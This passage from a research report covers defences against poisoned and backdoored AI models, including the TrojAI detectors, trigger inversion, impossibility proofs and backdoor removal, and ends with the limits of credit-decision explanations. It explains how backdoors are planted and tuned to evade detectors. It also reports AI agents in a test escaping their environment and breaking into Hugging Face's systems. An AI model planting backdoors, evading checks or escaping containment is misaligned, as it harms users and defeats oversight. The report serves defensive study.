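The earliest defence is provenance, a record of where each training document came from and when the developer collected it. If somebody later discovers a poisoned website, the developer can find every document taken from it and retrain without them. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes an auditable pipeline for clinical language models, which suggests that some developers are willing to open this process to inspection. But a record of origin doesn't show that a document is true, and it is of little use to a hospital if the supplier keeps it secret.

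A developer could also leave out every source that outsiders can write to. This would remove most of the easy ways to plant false information, but also a significant share of the medical text and a lot of the everyday language that helps a model understand patients. Curated sources contain errors too. PubMed, for example, includes papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

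To detect edited models, Han and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the original parameters, which a hospital can compare with the hash of its own copy. This reveals changes made after publication, but it can't detect earlier poisoning or a dishonest publisher. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so Han and colleagues propose a permanent log of updates, with automated medical tests and checks by clinicians before each update is accepted. Somebody would have to run this system, and nobody had tested it on a large scale when they wrote.

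Filters are meant to remove bad documents before training. Random tokens are fairly easy to detect, but a fluent article with a false conclusion is not. The size of the training data makes filtering harder. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a collection of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million of them. A filter that wrongly rejects only one good document in 1,000 would discard 260,000 to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. That loss may be acceptable, because the model would still have 99.9% of its data, but no person could review all the rejected documents. Souly and colleagues also cite a method that teaches a model how to respond to a prompt without including that prompt or response anywhere in the training data, so a filter that searches for either would not detect the attack.

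Defences used during fine-tuning have usually reduced attacks without eliminating them. In tests on seven small medical chatbots, the method in *SCOUT* (2025) cut one attack's success rate from 31–100% to 0–52%. Developers can also search the finished model for backdoors, as intelligence agencies have tried to do.

### Checking answers against a table of facts

A hospital can check a deployed model's output without knowing how the model was trained. Alber and colleagues first tried three simpler remedies: prompting a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 reliable medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful text. These results may understate how well the remedies work in practice because the researchers, unlike developers of commercial chatbots, had not trained their models to follow instructions.

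They had more success with a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "aspirin, may treat, headache". Theirs contained 416,302 facts about 21,706 concepts. GPT-4 broke each passage into statements of the same form, and software looked for each statement's closest match in the graph. If a statement had no match, the system flagged the passage as potentially harmful. A clinician can read the graph, unlike the language model, and see which statement caused the flag.

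The system caught 91.9% of harmful passages, the figure highlighted in NYU Langone's summary, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These figures look good partly because most of the test passages were harmful. Together with the published overall accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful, so flagging every passage would have been about 71% accurate. They also imply that the system flagged around 56% of the harmless passages.

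In ordinary use, harmful answers should be much rarer. Suppose a poisoned model gives 70 harmful answers in every 1,000, close to the rate of just over 7% that TechSpot reports for the smallest dose. At the same error rates, the system would catch about 64 of them and wrongly flag more than 500 of the 930 harmless ones. Only about one in nine flagged answers would be harmful. Doctors would soon ignore its warnings, although the system could still be useful for choosing which answers to audit.

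Many false alarms probably occur because a true statement is missing from the graph. A larger graph would help, but somebody would have to keep it up to date as medicine changes. Attackers can also target the graph, which software built from PubMed papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs with AI-written text. A list of facts that pharmacists maintain by hand would be harder to poison but would cover less. A short list might be enough for a few high-risk decisions, such as maximum doses.

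### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The clearest real cases of poisoning, such as those of the Gmail spam filter and VirusTotal, are in NIST's list. All the medical results above come from experiments on models that researchers trained or altered themselves. Alber and colleagues poisoned only their own small models, although NYU Langone's summary gives the impression that they attacked GPT-4 and Llama 2. The nearest thing to a public attack was PoisonGPT, an edited copy of GPT-J. Das and colleagues describe how its creators put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to show how easily somebody might unknowingly download a tampered model.

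A poisoned medical model could be in use without anyone having noticed. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health advice harms somebody, no record exists outside the company's platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Even if a patient did report a wrong answer, investigators would struggle to tell whether it came from poisoning, an ordinary mistake, or misinformation that its author never meant a model to read. Alber and colleagues point out that the web already contains plenty of such misinformation. A developer who collects it has the same problem as one whose data an attacker has poisoned.

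Attackers may also have little need to poison training data, because false information in a patient's notes can mislead a model straight away. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* (2026) reports that nine leading models could repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes or social-media discussions. To poison a model, attackers have to plant the text months in advance and hope that a developer collects it and that its effect survives later training. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants to influence many people over a long period, such as a company promoting a drug, and who can tolerate several failed attempts.

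## Intelligence agencies: searching trained models for backdoors

An organisation that buys or downloads a model often gets the parameters without the training data, so it can't look for poisoned documents and has to examine the model itself. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a programme to find out how well that works. The programme was called TrojAI, after "trojan", another word for a backdoor. Several teams competed to build detectors, programs that take a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains a backdoor. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe detectors that often worked well on small models, but they call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge.

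### Thousands of models with known answers

To test the detectors, NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, ranging from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round, NIST gave the teams some labelled models to learn from and withheld others. It ran the teams' detectors on the withheld models with no internet connection, so nobody could classify a model by hand. A team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours and gradually tune it to the withheld models without seeing them. Most rounds had a second withheld set to check for this.

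Early rounds used image classifiers trained to recognise traffic signs. A typical trigger was a coloured polygon on a sign, which made the model mistake one type of sign for another. Later triggers worked only in a certain colour or position, or tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. In one example from the object-detection rounds, a patch on a zebra made the model miss that animal but still detect the rest of the herd. The programme later covered malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models. One backdoored language model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product.

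The main score was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5. NIST had first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. It switched because the early detectors ranked models fairly well but gave unreliable probabilities. The switch made sense for a research contest, but a buyer checking a single model has nothing to rank it against and needs a reliable probability.

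### Weight analysis

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights, and the changes may leave a statistical trace. Weight analysis looks for that trace in four steps:

1. Collect many models that are known to be clean or backdoored.
2. Summarise each layer's weights in a set of numbers, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
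3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and give them to the classifier.

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same calculation with their weights in different places. A detector that compared weights position by position would find differences that don't affect the calculation. It can avoid this problem by comparing averages and singular values, which stay the same when the neurons change places, or by sorting the weights first.

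The method never has to run the suspect model on any input, which usually makes it fast. One team's results for seven rounds show how much its accuracy varied:

| Round | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection I | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Game-playing agents I | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Game-playing agents II | 0.95 | 0.23 |
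| Malware detection II | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection III | 0.72 | 0.97 |

In the last malware round, the team's detector ranked the models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than the score of about 0.69 it would have received for assigning every model a 50% probability of having a backdoor. It must therefore have assigned high probabilities to some wrong answers.

Weight analysis also tends to become less effective as models grow. A large network doing a simple task has many parameters it doesn't need, and a backdoor can be spread across them in tiny changes. Reese and colleagues add that the effect of size is hard to separate from other causes, since a larger model yields more numbers per layer and the classifier then needs more examples. Those examples are expensive, and teams had 1,000 labelled models in the first image round but only 12 in the first round on large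 language models. A hospital that downloads one large model will probably have none. If somebody made that model by fine-tuning a public one, however, the hospital can subtract the original weights and study only the difference, which makes the search much easier.

### Trigger inversion

The other main method tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early version for image classifiers, takes each possible answer t in turn and looks for a small patch that makes the model give that answer for almost any picture. If p is the pattern on the patch and m is a mask that marks which pixels it covers, the software solves

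minimise over m and p: average of L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ × (size of m)

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary picture, and L is small when the model answers t. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the patch small. The software follows the gradient, as an attacker does when designing an adversarial patch.

After the software finds the smallest patch for each answer, it compares the patches' sizes. Suppose a traffic-sign model has 40 possible answers, and 39 of them need a patch covering about a tenth of the picture. If the remaining answer, "speed limit 100", needs a patch covering only a hundredth, somebody may have trained the model with a backdoor that produces it. The comparison requires no other models, but the software needs some ordinary pictures.

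Text is harder to search because words don't blend into one another as colours do. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 33 trillion three-token phrases, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take more than 1,000 years. PICCOLO, one of the programme's methods for text, instead treats each word of the trigger as an adjustable mixture of many words. The software can then follow a gradient and convert the result back into real words.

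Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially for the larger models of the later rounds, but it needs far more computing than weight analysis. The defender also has to guess what kind of trigger to look for. A search for small patches, for example, is badly suited to finding a photo filter that changes every pixel. With a language model, the defender has to guess the harmful behaviour as well, because there is no fixed list of answers to try.

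A reconstructed trigger has a big advantage over a suspicious statistic because people can look at it and test it, but they may not recognise it. One team used image-generating AI to make reconstructed triggers clearer and entered the results in a competition, where 100 people had to pick the real trigger from eight options. Of these, 92% correctly identified a clownfish patch, but only 5% identified an elephant-skin texture, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

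### Perfect scores on an easy test

In the language-model round of April 2024, the best detectors from four teams each scored a perfect 1.0. However, there were only 12 sealed models, and an unintended flaw made the backdoors easier to detect. Each trigger was a fixed phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", repeated so often during fine-tuning that the model would complete it after the first word. An ordinary model would not consistently follow "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer". NIST's team made the planted behaviour less predictable in later work.

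The backdoors in that round also had to work at least 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but a buyer shouldn't treat the perfect scores as typical.

Unreliable backdoors are not always harder to find. The same researchers ran a similar test on models that answer questions about a passage of text. In the original round, every backdoor had scored above 0.75 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the model's output matches what the attacker wanted. Most of the new ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4, yet the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. It isn't clear why the language-model detectors did so much worse. They may have relied on the giveaway phrases,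 which a model learns less thoroughly when the backdoor is weak.

An unreliable backdoor is often good enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Such a backdoor is more useful to someone sending malware past a filter, who can keep trying, than to someone who has one chance to hide a truck from a drone.

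Many detectors were also sensitive to details of how a model had been trained, such as the number of passes through the data, and the teams had to do a lot of extra work to move from images to text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test models than combining several from one team, though the gain did not always appear on the second sealed set.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

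Neither of the two main methods explains what the model is computing. Interpretability research tries to, often by studying activations, the numbers a network produces internally as it processes an input. The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested two interpretability tools on TrojAI models.

A linear probe is the simpler one. The researchers recorded the activations h at one layer for inputs that set off the backdoor and for inputs that did not, and averaged each group. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

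w = mean(h with backdoor active) − mean(h with backdoor inactive)

To check a new input, the researchers multiplied its activations by w, entry by entry, and added up the results. A high total means the input resembles the first group. Across 40 language models, the probe from the best layer for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger and 0.865 for those whose response could come anywhere later in the text. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores slightly inflates these figures.

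But the researchers could build the probes only because they already knew the triggers. A buyer looking for an unknown backdoor has no labelled examples of it. Probes would be more useful to somebody who has found a backdoor but has to keep the model running, because the probes could raise an alarm whenever an input activates it.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. They learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept. The researchers trained them on two small question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored with the trigger word "playfully", using 16,384 features per layer. Some features did match concepts, such as quantity or music. If another had represented the backdoor, "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model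 than in the clean one. The researchers saw such differences in several layers, but they saw similar ones when they compared harmless inputs, including some with the control word "talkative". The result is inconclusive, and a test on one backdoored model can't show that the method never works.

Interpretability has advanced since then, but the leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering models to more immediate problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and explain how these work together. The team now favours research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including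 monitors that read a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

A search that finds a problem is much more informative than one that finds nothing. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who expects interpretability to help show that a model has harmful aims, "but failure to do so tells us little". The same goes for backdoors. If a reconstructed trigger reliably makes a model misread stop signs, the buyer has enough evidence to reject the model. If the search finds no trigger, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of trigger that the software didn't try.

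### False alarms and rare backdoors

Some models have weaknesses that look like backdoors although nobody planted them. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and a patch of grass can then act as a trigger. These weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, caused false alarms throughout the programme. Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the buyer wants to know. An attacker could exploit the grass patch as easily as a planted trigger, so an army should want to hear about it, but it would be wrong to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

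False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If somebody scans all 1,000 models:

- the backdoored model has a 90% chance of being among those flagged;
- about 50 of the 999 clean models are flagged too (999 × 0.05).

Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. In TrojAI's test sets, where about half the models had a backdoor, 95% of the models flagged by the same detector would have had one. ROC-AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

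Passing the scan lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the 50 false alarms to two or three, and about a quarter of the models that both flagged would be backdoored. This holds only if the two detectors' errors are independent. A natural weakness that caused a false alarm in the first may well cause one in the second.

The calculation also holds only if the attacker's backdoor is as easy to find as those in the tests. A careful attacker could run the public detectors before releasing a model and keep changing the backdoor until it passed. The 90% detection rate and the figure of 1 in 9,500 would then both be far too optimistic.

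### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Two mathematical results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) indicate that better detectors will not completely solve the problem. In both, a dishonest supplier trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret key, which lets the supplier get any answer they want by slightly changing the input.

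The first result applies to any classifier, but only when examiners have black-box access. Even if they could query both the backdoored model and a version without the backdoor, they could not feasibly find an input on which the two disagree. The proof assumes that examiners have limited computing power and that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also assumes. An examiner who could read the model's parameters and code might still notice the backdoor.

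The second result is narrower and covers examiners with white-box access. It applies to certain simple models that pass their input through randomly chosen features and learn only how to weight them. For these models, no efficient test can tell a backdoored version from a clean one, even given all the parameters and the training data. The proof assumes that the supplier secretly controls the random choices and that particular mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The result does not extend to ordinary deep networks, so it leaves open how well a backdoor in one can be hidden from an examiner with full access.

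Under these assumptions, no practical test can certify every model as free of backdoors. The second result also casts doubt on the idea that simple models are easier to secure. The models it covers are far simpler than a modern language model, yet an examiner can read every number in them and still not detect the backdoor.

But a defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed this for some cases in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input, without a constant term, and the model is usually right. Instead of asking for f(x), the defender picks a random r and calculates

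f(x + r) − f(r)

For a linear function, this equals f(x). The model never receives x itself, so the attacker's careful change to x no longer matches the key. Repeating the calculation with different values of r guards against the model's occasional errors. The method needs only black-box access, but its guarantee holds only if the true answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, and nobody knows of one for tumours in CT scans.

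### Removing a backdoor in practice

Reese and colleagues cite Goldwasser's work as evidence that removing backdoors could avoid some of the difficulties of detecting them, and TrojAI held rounds on removal in its last year. Some methods reject suspicious inputs or try to clean them, while others alter the model. Selective Amnesia, one of the more promising, trains the model on random labels so that it loses much of what it learned, then retrains it on a small set of clean examples. The retraining is meant to restore the useful skills but not the backdoor, since nothing in the clean examples would reintroduce it.

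NIST scored these methods by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in the backdoor's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, the repair's fidelity is 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. A perfect repair scores 1. In a published snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best of seven entries scored 0.52.

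No method can guarantee that a backdoor is gone. A repair may only make the trigger work less often, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often it still works. Repairing every model as a precaution usually makes clean models slightly less accurate. For a hospital, a small loss of accuracy on every scan may do more harm than a backdoor that probably isn't there.

### Trust in shared models

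Nobody has yet reported a hidden trigger in a real attack, according to Reese and colleagues, and scans of public model collections with TrojAI's methods found no coordinated campaign. Attackers have found easier ways to abuse these collections, and some have uploaded files that run malicious code as soon as somebody loads the model. The researchers who made PoisonGPT used a name that users could easily mistake for a trusted one.

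Models can also be altered after an honest developer has uploaded them. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers from Wiz, a security company, gained access to private and public models on Hugging Face through weaknesses in how the site separated its customers. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. An intruder with other aims might have tried to replace a widely used model.

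A user therefore can't rely on the site's reputation alone. A digital signature from the developer, checked against a key obtained elsewhere, would expose a replaced model even if the intruder had also replaced the published hash. This check takes seconds and works on models of any size, whereas searching the parameters is slow and uncertain. Like a hash, a signature can't reveal tampering by the developer or anyone else before the model was signed. Berghoff and colleagues point out that the software libraries used to build a model may contain backdoors too.

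The investigation of the break-in also suggests that people rarely look inside models in practice. METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry searched its 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability. The investigators couldn't even send questions to the main model involved, because OpenAI told them it was no longer available.

US defence buyers have begun to treat models as part of the supply chain. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to apply it to contractors. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering and theft. TrojAI's results suggest that a buyer should ask for full access to the parameters, the original version of any fine-tuned model, and records of the training data. Each makes a search for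 backdoors more likely to succeed, and a supplier can provide all of them under a confidentiality agreement.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a red team or a certification body test models before using them. An army can afford a red team, but most hospitals and schools can't. A certification body could keep the labelled models needed for weight analysis, run several unrelated detectors, and publish a hash of the exact file it examined. It would have to repeat the work every time the model was updated.

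## Finance: what an explanation of a credit decision can show

An army or a hospital can ask for a model's parameters before buying it, but a loan applicant sees only the lender's decision and any reasons given for it. Those reasons matter for security as well as fairness, because they are one of the few ways an outsider could notice that the lender used false data or that its model has a fault. When the model is complex, the reasons usually come from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. This explanation can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest.

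### The duty to give reasons

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice. As the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quotes these rules in *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the notice must state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

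The bureau has withdrawn its two circulars on how this duty applies to AI. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give specific reasons. The 2023 circular added that lenders could not pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate. Both were among nearly 70 documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. Its policy is now to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce the burden of compliance, as Cooley's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers* reports. The withdrawal did not change the law, so at the end of 2026 lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

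Other US authorities have become more active. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) explains that, from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and to let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). An applicant who sees the data can spot an error, such as somebody else's unpaid bill, but the data will not show how much that bill affected the decision.

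### A ten-euro phone contract

In the EU's leading case on explanations, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month phone contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked how, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted its earlier assessment. It refused to say more, citing a trade secret.

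A Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need to understand her credit score. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check that this information was true, the agency would also have to give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

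In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's model does not excuse it from this duty. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the woman the company had scored, how far different data would have changed the result. They also required the company to explain the gap between the score it had sent her and the assessment it had used.

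A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The judges ruled out a blanket exception like the one in Austrian law, which had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This is a sensible compromise for security because an official can compare the explanation with the model without publishing the formula, but it depends on officials having the time and skill to do so. CK may receive a clear explanation that she cannot verify, and the agency had already sent her a score that contradicted the real one.

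Newer EU laws extend the GDPR right to an explanation. That right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas the revised Consumer Credit Directive covers any credit assessment that involves such processing (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The directive's rules, which have applied since 20 November 2026, also let consumers ask for a person to review the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). None of these laws prescribes a method for producing the explanation.

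### Sharing out a score

A lender with a simple points table can read the reasons for a decision from it. For a complex model, lenders often use feature attribution, a kind of post-hoc explanation that gives each input feature a share of the responsibility for an output. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members.

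Suppose a model gives loan applicants a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and uses only their income and debt. One applicant has a high income and low debt. To see what each feature contributes, the software calculates four scores:

| Features taken into account | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| High income only | 0.50 |
| Low debt only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The model can't run with a gap in its input, so the software fills each gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. The first row, known as the baseline, is therefore the score of a typical applicant.

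If the software adds income first, income raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50, a gain of 0.20. If it adds debt first and then income, income raises the score from 0.40 to 0.90, a gain of 0.50. The Shapley value of income is the average of the two gains:

(0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35

Low debt adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.25. The two values add up to 0.60, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.

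For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the software uses only the features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when feature i is added to S.

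With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values. The best-known tool is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Its mathematical appeal is that Shapley values are the only shares that meet three conditions, which *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) restates from the 2017 paper. The shares must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. These conditions make the division fair in a particular sense, but it does not answer every question an applicant might ask.

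### What the shares leave out

The table shows that without her high income, the applicant's score would fall by 0.50, from 0.90 to 0.40, which is more than income's share of 0.35. High income and low debt together add 0.30 more than the sum of what each adds alone. The Shapley calculation splits this bonus equally between them, but the applicant would lose all of it without her high income. An applicant who sees only the two shares cannot tell that there was a bonus.

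The shares also don't show how a slightly different income would have changed the decision. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.80 and above. If the applicant earned a tenth less, her score might be 0.85 under one model, enough for the loan, and 0.60 under another, although both models produced the same four numbers in the table. To find out, somebody has to change the income and run the model again. This produces a counterfactual explanation, such as "with an income of $48,000 you would have got the loan", which is close to what the judges suggested for CK.

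The choice of baseline can change whether a feature counts for or against an applicant. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to the score for each $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $45,000. If the average applicant earns $40,000, her income contributes +0.05. If the lender instead compares her only with people who narrowly qualified, and they earn $55,000 on average, her income contributes −0.10. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may use either comparison to choose the reasons it gives for a refusal. Two lenders with identical models could therefore follow the rules and still send the same applicant different reasons.

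### Explanations of scrambled models

Some explanation methods barely depend on the model they are meant to explain. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested maps that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image model's answer. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, which destroyed what it had learned. The maps should then have changed completely, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. These two methods mostly traced the edges of objects, which looks convincing whether or not the model uses those edges. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, passed the test.

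An explanation method that passes its tests can still miss a fault that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on artefacts they had added to images, such as a small tag, a stripe or a blurred background. They tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know what the artefact was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for the blur, which has no clear location to highlight. Some also highlighted the artefact when the model did not rely on it. A backdoor is this kind of unknown fault, and an attacker can choose one that is hard to see.

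Different explanation methods can also give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), using data that included German credit records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, in what order, and whether a feature had helped or hurt. Data scientists who took part in the study had no principled way to choose between them, and many relied on a favourite. More recently, *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), which deals with oil and gas prospecting, found that SHAP can rank the same inputs completely differently from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case.

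Sometimes the factors behind a credit decision have no correct order of importance. Income and monthly spending, for example, tend to rise together, so one model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In its simulations with two equally important features, SHAP's order flipped nearly 50% of the time. When one feature was slightly more important, the flip rate was still 48% for the standard version of SHAP and 34% for a version meant to account better for causes. A lender that retrains its model every quarter could therefore give similar applicants different main reasons without any real change in policy.

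Explanations are more reliable when one feature clearly dominates, so a notice that names one overwhelming reason is more trustworthy than one that ranks four of similar weight. *GradCFA* (2026) compared SHAP with a counterfactual method on three data sets, and both ranked the same feature first each time. In the credit data, this feature was prior default. When the researchers held it fixed, their software found no other change that would reverse the decision, whereas holding debt fixed made little difference.

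### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate parts, the shares for the whole are the sums of the shares for the parts. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

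Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant scores 0.45 against a baseline of 0.60. Completeness requires the explanation to attribute the whole difference, −0.15, to income, however the model scores other incomes. Earning slightly more might raise the score in one such model and lower it in another, where the score dips just above the applicant's income. The explanation is the same in both cases, so an applicant who used it to predict the effect of a pay rise could do no better than guess.

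The theorem extends this to realistic models if the type of model can bend in such ways, as neural networks easily can, and if the user has no strong additional information about the data or how the lender trained the model. Under these conditions, nobody can conclude that the shares beat random guessing at predicting how the model would respond to a changed input, advising applicants on what to change, or finding features that the model should not rely on. For very simple models the result is weaker, but the shares still lead to wrong predictions with significant probability.

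A lender can avoid the second condition by building its model so that the score never falls when income rises, as many credit models already do. This rules out the model with the dip, so applicants know that a pay rise will not lower their score, though not how much it will help. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. This can show whether $5,000 more in income would have changed the decision, without using shares.

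*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends attribution on similar grounds, arguing that each of its well-known failures occurs when somebody uses a method to answer a question it was not designed for, often without stating the baseline. This defence is fair to the methods, but it does little to help an applicant, who wants to know what caused the refusal and how to reverse it. Another test suggests that even specialists should be cautious about attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a neural network and then edited those features to measure their real effects. Most of the apparent links between the SHAP scores and the measured effects disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

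Researchers have also shown that a dishonest lender could make its explanations hide the real grounds for its decisions.

Legal writers disagree about what kind of explanation a lender should have to give. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that an applicant who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) questions whether the law needs the calculation at all, since courts do not usually try to reconstruct exactly how a result came about. On this view, a lender should have to justify its decision with good reasons, as a judge does. This may well protect better against unfairness, but it is less useful against tampering, because a lender could write a good justification for refusing an applicant whose score a poisoned model had wrongly lowered.

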